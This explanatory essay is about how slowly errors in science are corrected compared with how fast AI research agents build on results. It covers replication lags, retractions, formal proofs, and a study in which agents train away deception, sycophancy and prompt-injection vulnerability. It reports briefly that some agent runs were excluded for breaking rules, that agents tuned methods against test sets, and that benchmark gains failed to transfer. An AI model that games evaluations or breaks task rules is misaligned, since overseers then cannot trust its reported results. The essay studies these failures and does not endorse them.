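Even published replications can be hard to find. In *Replication Studies*, Liang, Marriott and Purchase (2026) collected 86 replications from research on data visualisation. Their first keyword search missed 13 relevant papers in the database they were using, 12 of which did not mention replication in the title or abstract. A researcher about to build on one of the original studies would probably have missed its replication too.

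The recorded time between a study and its replication varies widely. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) covers 24 replication papers on how people use security tools. Five appeared within a year of the original, and the longest gap was ten years. In economics, Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, found that 78 percent of replications came three to eight years after the original and the rest nine to 21 years after. They excluded gaps of less than three years because they needed a record of earlier citations, so their figures omit some faster replications. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. On average, the originals dated from about 2007 and the failed replications from about 2017.

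Large replication projects give firmer dates, though their timing depends largely on when someone organised and funded them. *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016) repeated 18 experiments and confirmed 11. An earlier project in psychology supplied the 98 articles that *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) used to study citations.

| Studies repeated | Originals published | Replications published | Gap |
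|---|---|---|---|
| 18 economics experiments | 2011–2014 | 2016 | 2–5 years |
| 98 psychology articles | 2008 | 2015 | 7 years |
| 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences | 2009–2018 | 2026 | 8–17 years |

These gaps may overstate how long specialists remain unaware of a problem. Researchers who can't reproduce an effect may stop working on it and warn colleagues without publishing anything. But such warnings don't reach everyone, and people outside the field are the least likely to hear them.

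### What accumulates before the correction

Many papers have already been cited repeatedly by the time someone checks them. In Coupé and Reed's sample of 204 economics studies, 31 percent had fewer than ten citations when the replication appeared, and 43 percent had between 10 and 50. About 15 percent had at least 100, and three studies had more than 1,000.

Most recorded citations to retracted papers also come before the retraction notice. *Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* cites a large analysis of open-access articles in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The analysis found almost 50,000 citations to retracted papers, about 13,000 of them made after the retraction. Making notices more visible could not have prevented the other three-quarters or so, which came before the retraction. That share would be somewhat lower if every paper had been followed for longer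 after its retraction, but it supports the idea that the time taken to correct an error matters, as well as how widely the correction spreads.

Researchers start relying on a result before their citations of it appear, because they must first write up their work and get it through review and publication. A study that began just before a retraction may therefore come out a year or more later, and its citation of the retracted paper may look careless. If researchers learn of the error and abandon a project before publishing, the wasted work leaves no citations.

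### What happens after the correction

Researchers build on a result more slowly after it is retracted, but a failed replication barely changes how fast they build on it. In the previous section's simple model, they stopped building on a wrong result once someone had exposed it.

Coupé and Reed cite two studies that compared retracted biomedical papers with similar papers that had not been retracted. One found that retraction reduced yearly citations by 65 percent and the other by 69 percent. Papers on related subjects also lost 5 to 10 percent of their citations, so some researchers may have become wary of the whole topic. Retracted papers still receive about a third of their usual citations, and more than 94 percent of the citations made after a retraction in biomedicine do not mention it, in line with Bakker's estimate.

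Failed replications have much less effect. Von Hippel compared psychology articles that had replicated with articles that had failed to replicate. Failure reduced citations by only 5 to 9 percent, too little to distinguish from no effect in a sample of that size. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it. Coupé and Reed matched each economics study with others that had gained nearly the same number of citations in each earlier year. They found no sign that a negative replication reduced a study's citations.

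Clark and colleagues are more optimistic. They had more than twice as many papers as von Hippel, and used each paper's earlier citations to predict how often it would have been cited without the failed replication. The average paper received about 21 citations a year instead of the predicted 24, a decline of 14 percent, and the decline grew over time. Their method cannot rule out other causes, such as psychologists becoming more sceptical of a whole line of research. The results are compatible with von Hippel's, since his sample of 98 articles could easily have missed a modest decline.

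Some of the remaining citations will be critical. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke and colleagues, 2021) examined how researchers cited four prominent studies after replications across many laboratories strongly contradicted their findings. As Clark and colleagues summarise the results, favourable citations fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. A single failed replication is often ambiguous, so citations should not always fall sharply. Even so, a decline of between zero and a seventh means that researchers continue to build on a result after a failed replication, contrary to the model's assumption. If the original result is wrong, its error can continue to spread at nearly the same rate.

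### How many dependents inherit the error

Medical researchers can measure how much later work depends on a study without relying only on citation counts, which are a less direct measure. Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the numerical results of several studies. Anyone with the data can remove a retracted study, repeat the calculation and see whether the answer changes.

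Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They started with 1,330 retracted clinical trials, which had been cited 82,398 times, and found 847 systematic reviews that had used the trials' data. About 62 percent of these reviews were published before any of the trials in them had been retracted. The researchers exactly reproduced 3,902 of the reviews' meta-analyses, then removed the retracted trials from them.

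Removing the retracted trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4 percent of the meta-analyses, so that a treatment that had seemed better now seemed worse, or vice versa. In 16.0 percent, the result gained or lost statistical significance. About one in five changed in at least one of these ways. One of the affected reviews had combined 19 trials and found a significant difference between two drugs for nausea after surgery. Only three of those trials remained after the removal, and the difference disappeared.

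The one in five is an imperfect estimate of s, the share of dependents that inherit an error, because some retracted trials may have had accurate data and some changes in significance are slight. Meta-analyses also dilute errors by averaging across studies. Retracted trials made up only a sixth of the studies in the typical meta-analysis, and results changed more often when the meta-analysis included few studies. In research where each step relies on a single earlier result, s could be considerably higher.

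Xu and colleagues' counts also allow a rough estimate of the reproduction number along this one path. They found 847 reviews for 1,330 retracted trials, or 0.64 per trial. Removing the trials would have substantially changed the conclusions of 68 reviews, about one in 12 of those they could recalculate, which gives about 0.05 seriously wrong reviews per retracted trial. Even if one in five reviews counts as wrong, the number is only 0.13. Xu and colleagues emphasize a different average, about three contaminated reviews per trial, but it covers only the 312 trials that reviewers used.

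An R of 0.05 or 0.13 is far below 1, which counts against the idea that errors already multiply freely throughout human science. But it leaves out much, including later trials, laboratory work and any review without a meta-analysis. Errors can also spread to more documents at the next step, from reviews to guidelines. Xu and colleagues found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that drew on the 68 distorted reviews, or 2.3 per review. Not all of these inherited an error. For example, one guideline on nausea after surgery cited the review of anti-nausea drugs but did not use the comparison that had changed.

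Smaller studies differ on how much retracted papers affect meta-analyses. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes one study in which removing retracted papers made no significant difference to 229 meta-analyses, and another in which it changed the results of more than half of 22. One meta-analysis found that the drug ivermectin reduced deaths from COVID-19, but the finding no longer held when researchers removed two publications. The effect of removing a paper depends heavily on the number and size of the other studies in the meta-analysis.

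All these estimates exclude suspicious trials that journals have not retracted. Shivantha and colleagues cite a screening of 374 trials in 18 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful systematic reviews. The screeners judged 95 trials, or 25 percent, too untrustworthy to include. Removing them changed 14 reviews and made an important difference to the conclusions of six. This effect is much larger than the one Xu and colleagues found, although the screeners' judgement is weaker evidence against a trial than a retraction.

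*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5 percent of affected systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Some reviews are already wrong when they are published. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 38 percent appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Software that notifies authors when work they rely on is retracted could help with both problems.

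People who depend on a result sometimes stop using it without waiting for the journal to retract it. Shivantha and colleagues describe a fertility guideline that had recommended a thyroid hormone for some women with mild thyroid problems. The journal had only corrected one of the trials behind that advice, but the guideline's committee excluded it, which reversed the recommendation. In another case, guidance on a device used in caesarean births changed only after the main trial was retracted, five years after the first concerns.

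### Cold fusion, Surgisphere and Voevodsky

How long an error stands depends on who wants to use the result and what it takes to check it, and averages hide how much these matter. On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a tabletop experiment at the University of Utah. They had passed an electric current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry. If they were right, the world had a cheap new source of energy.

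Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment. Some reported success at first, including a team at Georgia Tech that withdrew its claim within days after finding that its neutron detector was reacting to heat. On 1 May, less than six weeks after the announcement, researchers from Caltech presented detailed negative results at a meeting of the American Physical Society. Most physicists soon considered the matter settled, and in November a panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive.

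The cold fusion claim was corrected quickly because almost anyone who wanted to build on it first had to reproduce it. It also helped that the equipment was fairly cheap, the claim contradicted well-established physics and success would have made a laboratory famous. When the people who use a result have to check it themselves, checking automatically keeps pace with building. There was still some waste, since the state of Utah committed $5 million to cold fusion research and the institute it paid for closed in 1991. The correction did not depend on a retraction, so a study of retraction lags would miss one of the quickest reversals in modern science.

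In May 2020 the cardiologist Mandeep Mehra and colleagues published two papers about COVID-19 using patient records supplied by Surgisphere, a small American company. The paper in *The Lancet* reported that patients who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. It supposedly drew on 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals. Within days, readers noticed that it included more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded by then. Surgisphere refused to give independent auditors its full data, and on 4 June *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the other paper, retracted both.

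The *Lancet* paper had stood for 13 days, long enough for the World Health Organization to suspend the hydroxychloroquine part of an international trial, which it resumed on 3 June. Citation counts would not have captured this dependence, because it began and ended before most researchers could have written a paper. Whether a latency of two weeks is short depends on how quickly people act on the result.

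A quick and highly publicised retraction did not stop people from citing one of Mehra and colleagues' papers. The paper was retracted within about a month of publication, but Joëts and Mignon report that it had 1,872 citations by 6 February 2025, most of which must have come after the retraction. Some will cite the paper as a famous scandal, so the number does not show how many authors relied on its findings.

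Errors can go unnoticed even in mathematics, where a proof contains everything a reader needs to check it. Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described an example from his own work in a 2014 essay. A paper he wrote in 1992–93 became part of the foundation for a new theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their research, but none of them noticed a mistake in the proof of a key lemma, an intermediate result on which others rely.

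Voevodsky found the error himself in 1999–2000, while giving a series of lectures at which the mathematician Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be rescued as stated, but Voevodsky proved a weaker and more complicated version that turned out to be enough for all of its applications. Corrected arguments appeared in 2006, about 13 years after the original paper. The latency was long and many other results depended on this one, but almost none of their conclusions turned out to be false. In the model's terms, s was close to zero, though nobody could have known that before the repair.

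Voevodsky thought that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. They could use the lemma just by citing it, and its author's reputation made a check seem unnecessary, whereas using the cold fusion result meant testing it. The experience helped turn Voevodsky towards proofs that a computer can check.

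Another of Voevodsky's errors lasted even longer. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about the relation between algebraic structures and geometric shapes. In 1998 Carlos Simpson circulated an argument that the theorem could not be true, but did not identify the faulty step in its proof. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and convinced themselves that it did not apply. Voevodsky did not accept that Simpson was right until the autumn of 2013, 15 years later.

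## How quickly do automated research systems build on their own results?

Human researchers usually need months to get from one published result to the next. An automated research system can do it in an hour or two, because the agents that produce a result can read and extend it immediately. An agent is a language model that can search the web, write and run code, and decide what to do next.

The best documented example is an August 2026 study at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. These include deception, in which a model under pressure states something it knows to be false, and sycophancy, in which it gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

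### One cycle, step by step

Before the research begins, four agents search the literature and write a shared survey of existing methods, with instructions for reproducing each. Five research agents then work in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour. Each repeats the following cycle for up to 48 hours, or until scores level off:

1. The agent reads the survey, its notes on its own earlier attempts and a leaderboard that ranks every method the team has tried. It searches the web again and ranks a few candidate methods.
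2. It writes up its first choice as a short paper without results. The system freezes this text before training, so the agent can't adjust its reasons to fit the score.
3. One automated reviewer reads the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data. Another compares the code with the paper. If the agent edits the code afterwards, it needs a new approval.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
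5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for the misbehaviour, and on three tests of general ability. The agent receives the scores but never sees the questions.
6. The result goes to a forum with a copy of the code, and any of the five agents can extend it in its next cycle.

The 30 minutes cover only training. Scoring has its own budget of about half an hour, and reading, writing and review take time too. Five agents working for 48 hours put in 240 agent-hours and produced about 150 scored methods for each kind of misbehaviour, so the cycle time was around 1.6 hours, or less if a team stopped early. Because the agents worked in parallel, a new result appeared about every 19 minutes.

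Cycles were longer when the models were larger. In two more runs, 12 agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

| Model size, in parameters | Agents | Duration | Scored results | Agent-hours per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–7 billion | 5 | Up to 48 hours | About 150 | Up to 1.6 |
| 32 billion | 12 | 7 days | 340 | 5.9 |
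| 72 billion | 12 | 7 days | 227 | 8.9 |

Cycle time depends on what the system is allowed to change as well as on model size. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. To keep the cycles short, they let it change only the training data, not the training method. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, or roughly one every 70 minutes. The best scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, against 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Research on one model can therefore be used to improve a stronger one within days.

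### What the evaluator catches

Together, the review and the evaluator stop many errors before other agents build on them. A method that fails review gets no score, and one that clearly damages general ability can't win, however much it reduces the misbehaviour. If a training method doesn't work, or works only by making the model much worse at arithmetic, the team finds out within the same cycle.

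However, the test of general ability is fairly loose. It rejects a method only if the drop in score is too large to be chance, which with 200 to 300 questions per test means roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. All ten winning methods scored lower on following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, and all ten passed. Any one of these drops could be chance, but ten out of ten are hard to explain that way, so an evaluator that judges results one at a time can miss a fault they all share.

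Noise in the scores is another source of error. If 150 equally good methods each received a score with a typical random error of two points, the highest-scoring one would on average look about five points better than it was. Agents choose what to extend partly by looking at the leaderboard, so a lucky score can lead them to build on a method. But each extension is scored afresh, and its score will tend to fall back towards the true level. A lucky score is therefore more likely to waste a few cycles than to start a long line of errors.

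### Six hours to pass the best human idea

The winning methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour, including on an additional benchmark that Chen and colleagues had hidden from the agents. For comparison, the team recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten kinds. The agents' best method overtook the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

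In three of those cases the agents had little to beat, because no human idea both passed the test of general ability and scored above zero. In the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. The humans also had to submit their ideas without seeing a score, whereas the agents could learn from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that the best of many noisy scores is biased upwards. They excluded 2.4 percent of the agents' runs for breaking the rules.

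The agents beat the humans by repeating the cycle. For compounding errors, this method matters more than the win, because a team that repeats the cycle 150 times in two days has many opportunities to build on a mistake.

### Do the agents really depend on one another?

A shared forum doesn't prove that agents build on one another's results, since they could read the results and ignore them. Chen and colleagues tested this by removing the forum and the leaderboard from a run on sycophancy. The best method then closed 17.1 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 23.3 percent when the agents could share. This is weak evidence, because they ran each version once and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these 6.2 points.

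The agents tended to converge on similar methods. In one experiment, each member of a team started from a different human idea for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's refusals. The extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, or six hours at the average pace, and most of the later methods belonged to a single family. On sycophancy, 98 percent of methods used the same basic approach. Some of this agreement comes from the literature, which favours certain methods, and from the survey that all five agents read.

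A wrong recipe in the survey can reach the whole team at once, but a low score will probably expose it. A flawed benchmark is more serious, because all 150 methods depend on the assumption that the benchmarks measure the misbehaviour, and scores from those benchmarks can't show that the assumption is wrong. Chen and colleagues checked the assumption by hand before the agents started, reading about 25 questions and 25 model answers from each candidate benchmark.

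### An earlier study and what failed to transfer

Chen and colleagues built on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, from earlier in 2026, in which agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. This task is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

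Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. A training run took less than two hours, so each agent had time for more than 40 in a row. The agents shared findings and code throughout. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and the researchers acknowledge that this let the agents tune their methods against the test set.

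Wen and colleagues then tried two of the methods on judging mathematical answers and computer code. The agents had developed them on a different task, judging which of two chatbot replies people prefer. The best method worked on both new tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's first guesses, which were much less accurate on code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect they questioned the model too crudely, so the method itself may be sound. Either way, its high score on small models did not show that it would work where Anthropic would want to use it.

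People found these failures only when they moved the methods to a new setting. On the original task, the scores came quickly and were correct for what they measured. An agent that built on the second method for work on code would have inherited its weakness, and more scoring on chatbot replies would not have revealed it.

### Research speed inside AI companies

Both studies used problems that allow fast cycles because a computer can score every attempt. Most research is harder to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes research more broadly at one company. By mid-August, coding agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, whereas before June their total running time had been less than the human staff's. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since tracking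 began in January 2025, though computing power had grown too.

Those figures measure agents' activity, which doesn't always produce work that others can use. A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents succeed. In October, they completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, without human help. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users.

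People therefore still step in often. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Each intervention slows the work but gives someone a chance to notice that an earlier step was wrong. As agents need less help, building gets faster and some of these informal checks disappear.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes alone half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons double about every 3.6 months.

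A time horizon gives a rough idea of how much work a single job can involve when nobody inspects it until the end. It doesn't measure cycle time, since a model may finish a 27-hour task far sooner than a person would. If an agent makes a mistake near the start of a long, uninspected job, it may build on that mistake through work that would take a person several working days.

Research as a whole has accelerated much less than these cycles suggest. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily judge the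 estimate.

A twofold overall gain is plausible even where some steps are many times faster, because the slowest steps then take up most of the time. OpenAI expects the main bottlenecks to be computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate. If building speed has also doubled and checking has not sped up, errors that were dying out will now multiply only if their reproduction number was already above one half.

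### A search that took 21 hours

In biology, the fast part of a research cycle can run far ahead of the slow part. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that agents had found a previously unknown enzyme system alongside an array of repeated DNA. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 agents searched a huge DNA database for 21 hours (Bassi, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*), and one of them spotted the repeats by eye (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*).

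Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the system's function was still unknown in early October, 15 days after the announcement. In that time, the agents could have run 17 more searches as long as the original. Finding out what an enzyme does takes laboratory experiments, and Anthropic has set up its own laboratory to do them. The history of CRISPR suggests that this can take decades. Biologists first described its repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007.

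Checking that the pattern exists is easier, because others can look in the same kind of data. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told reporters that the pattern was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work there. This match may be weak confirmation, because the findings may not be independent. The Copenhagen team had shared its work with Claude, and Rodríguez Mestre thinks people may have guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

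So far the delay has probably done little harm. Nobody can make a gene-editing tool from an enzyme without knowing what it does, so the most important work that would build on the discovery has to wait. The risk would be greater if agents proposed a plausible function and other agents designed hundreds of experiments around it before anyone tested it.

### Why 30,720 cycles is a misleading number

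In Joëts and Mignon's sample, half of the retracted papers had stood for at least 640 days before retraction. A system that trained a new model every half-hour could complete 30,720 rounds of research in that time.

At 1.6 hours per cycle, one of Chen and colleagues' agents would complete 9,600 cycles in 640 days, but this figure exaggerates how quickly the agents build on their results. At the pace of the run on the largest open model, an agent would complete about 1,700 cycles in the same period. None of their runs lasted longer than a week, so an error had far less than 640 days to spread before people looked at the results.

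A more serious problem is that the comparison combines the building speed of automated research with the verification latency of journals. Journals correct papers slowly, but Chen and colleagues' agents get a score in the same cycle, before anyone extends the method. For errors that the score can expose, the latency is shorter than the cycle time and the reproduction number is close to zero, so by that measure automated research is much safer than human science.

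But the benchmarks may not measure what matters, and finding that out takes longer. Chen and colleagues gave one team a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is supposed to process. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not used, it closed 2.0 percent and minus 11.9 percent, so on the second the model did worse than before training.

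Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with three teams of eight agents, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark. Together the teams scored 453 methods, and all three made progress on their own benchmark. When the researchers tested the three winning methods on benchmarks that their teams had not used, the average change was close to zero. The agents had received hundreds of prompt scores and built on them for many cycles, yet almost nothing they learned applied beyond their own benchmark. The main study therefore used several benchmarks at once.

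Using several benchmarks helps, but scores on them can still improve without matching progress on the real aim. For two kinds of misbehaviour, Chen and colleagues took methods from the bottom, middle and top of the leaderboard and audited the resulting models with Petri. In Petri, one AI system invents situations that might provoke the misbehaviour, and another rates the worst response from 1 (safe) to 10.

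| Model audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Lowest-ranked method | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Middle of the leaderboard | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard were much safer than the untrained model, so the scores did reflect real differences in safety. But the top methods were hardly safer than the middle ones, despite their higher benchmark scores. The lowest-ranked method for deception had a positive benchmark score but made the model worse. Four methods for each kind of misbehaviour are too few to establish a general pattern, and small models may have no room for further improvement. Still, an agent using the leaderboard to choose which method to extend would see a large difference between the top and middle methods, although the audit found almost none.

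The audit is only a substitute for observing models in real use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Agents also do not yet help much with designing better measures. METR asked models to invent new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of their ideas useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

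Chen and colleagues expect harder kinds of misbehaviour to appear only when a model works on its own for days, and they expect that observing them reliably will require many long runs. Suppose a test for one of these takes three days, and a team of five keeps building on its quick scores in the meantime. If the team produces one new method every 19 minutes, it would produce about 225 more before the first test finished.

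## Does checking speed up as much as research does?

If a test needs a model to run for three days, it takes three days however many agents are waiting for the result. Some other checks now take hundreds of times less human work than they used to. Whether checking keeps up with building therefore depends on what limits the speed of the check:

- Computation is the limit when a machine can do nearly the whole job, as with a formal proof. These checks now take hours or days.
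- Human attention is the limit when someone has to read, judge or decide. Referees, editors and software maintainers often take months.
- The world is the limit when the answer depends on events that nobody can hurry, such as patients recovering or cells growing. These checks take months or years.

Many checks involve all three, and the slowest part sets the pace.

### Proofs that a computer can check

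In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation. It implies that some polynomials with short descriptions take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. One example is the permanent of a square table of numbers, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can compute determinants quickly, but for permanents over ordinary numbers, the number of steps grows faster than any power of the table's size.

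Both companies also published their proofs in Lean, a proof checker. Anthropic's formal version has about 73,000 lines, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's appeared less than four hours later and has about 440,000, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (新智元, 2026). A computer had therefore checked the reasoning before anyone outside the companies could build on it. For errors of logic, the verification latency was zero, whereas Voevodsky's mistake survived about seven years of seminars and use. But two days after publication, no mathematician had yet gone through Anthropic's whole proof, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026).

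Writing the formal version of a proof used to be the slow part of checking it, but AI has made it much faster. Mathematicians expected to need several years to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An Anthropic model did it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems on the way, according to SiliconANGLE. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) wrote about a week later that this had "hardly caused a stir".

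Checking a new theorem can take even less time. In September, OpenAI proved that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity, a point where the mathematical description breaks down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. Formalising and checking it took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long, and OpenAI used a less capable model for this than for the discovery.

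Software has seen a similar change. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts about 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs it found. The comparison is loose, because the seL4 proof covers everything the program is supposed to do and the new proofs cover narrower properties. *lf-lean*, by Anthropic's partner in the project, Theorem Labs, gives a more direct comparison. It reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from one proof language to another and verified the translation. This took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand, a roughly 300-fold reduction.

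### What the proof checker leaves open

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Take VP ≠ VNP. In some number systems 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. Mathematicians need a different polynomial to prove the theorem there, as 新智元 explains. A formal statement that left out these systems would be true but weaker than Anthropic's title, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", and Lean would still accept a proof of it. Worse, if a mistake in the definitions meant that no polynomial counted as easy to compute, the theorem would be trivial and Lean would accept that too.

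To rule this out, a reader only needs to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, not all 73,000 lines, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions. A computer can help by trying to prove that two separately written versions of a statement are equivalent.

Even an accurate statement may not settle the question people cared about. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so an outside force must set it moving. The official wording of the Navier–Stokes problem allows this, but a mathematician interested in fluids without such a force would need another theorem. One of the software proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. Anyone who used the library for larger inputs would be relying on something nobody has proved.

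Anthropic points out that mathematicians can take months or years to understand a new result well enough to trust it. Formal proof replaces months of expert reading with hours of computation and a short human check. But it only works where people can state exactly what they want to know, which excludes most empirical research.

### Rerunning papers and reading them for errors

The nearest equivalent for data analysis is to rerun the original calculation. A computer can often do this in minutes if the authors have shared their data and code, but usually they haven't, and a faster computer doesn't help when the data are missing. In a sample of 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, data were available for only 24 percent. Researchers tested 143 papers and obtained exactly the published results for 54 percent, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration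 Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The figure was 77 percent when the authors had shared both data and code, and 11 percent when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

AI agents have become good at rerunning a paper's code. CORE-Bench, a test by Siegel and colleagues, gives an agent the code and data from a paper and asks for particular results. In 2024 the best agent scored 21 percent on the hardest level. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 95 percent after the researchers corrected mistakes in the grading.

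Judging whether the analysis supports the paper's claims is harder. In REPRO-Bench, a 2025 test by Chuxuan Hu and colleagues, agents rate how reproducible social science papers are, using the papers' own data and code. The best existing agent rated 21.4 percent of papers correctly, and one the researchers designed for the task reached 36.6 percent.

Models that looked for errors by reading papers also raised many false alarms in 2025. Guijin Son and colleagues built a test called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 known errors, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found 21.1 percent of these errors, and only 6.1 percent of the problems it reported matched known errors. It raised about 15 apparent false alarms for every known error it found, though some may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. The ratio would be worse in the ordinary literature, because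 every paper in SPOT contained at least one serious error.

These results come from models that are now far behind the best, and stronger ones probably do much better. In a case from February 2026, a careful procedure caught a fatal flaw that the first human readers had missed. Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, had a Google model review a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough, search its own review for invented problems, and then revise it. The model found that the preprint's definition required a property to hold perfectly, while its construction achieved the property only statistically. But we can't tell from a single success how often the procedure raises false alarms.

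*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) argues that better models alone won't solve the problem, partly because of how scientists write. An author knows which evidence supports which claim but turns this into continuous prose, so every reader has to work out the connections again. Ma proposes publishing an explicit map of claims, evidence and assumptions with each paper. The author would make the map once, and people or machines could then check one link at a time.

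Ma also argues that generation has a built-in advantage, because a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while somebody must apply a better checker to each of them. This is less convincing, since machines can also check thousands of papers in parallel. But if a person has to investigate each alarm, faster detection only moves the backlog from checking to investigation.

### Predicting which studies will replicate

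Replication needs new data, so it would save years if a machine could predict from the paper which results would fail. In 2019 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started a programme called SCORE to find out. It grew to 865 researchers and included the replications by Tyner and colleagues.

Three teams built automated systems to predict which claims would replicate, using methods that included artificial markets, in which software traders bet on the outcome of a replication. None of the systems did so consistently. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*, by Rajtmajer and colleagues, concludes that the systems matched the distribution of human judgements fairly well but could not separate claims that replicated from those that didn't. Human forecasters were right in 76 or 78 percent of cases, depending on how the researchers gathered their predictions.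 Brian Nosek, who leads the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times (2026) that the machines detected some signal but would need to be much more accurate to use on their own.

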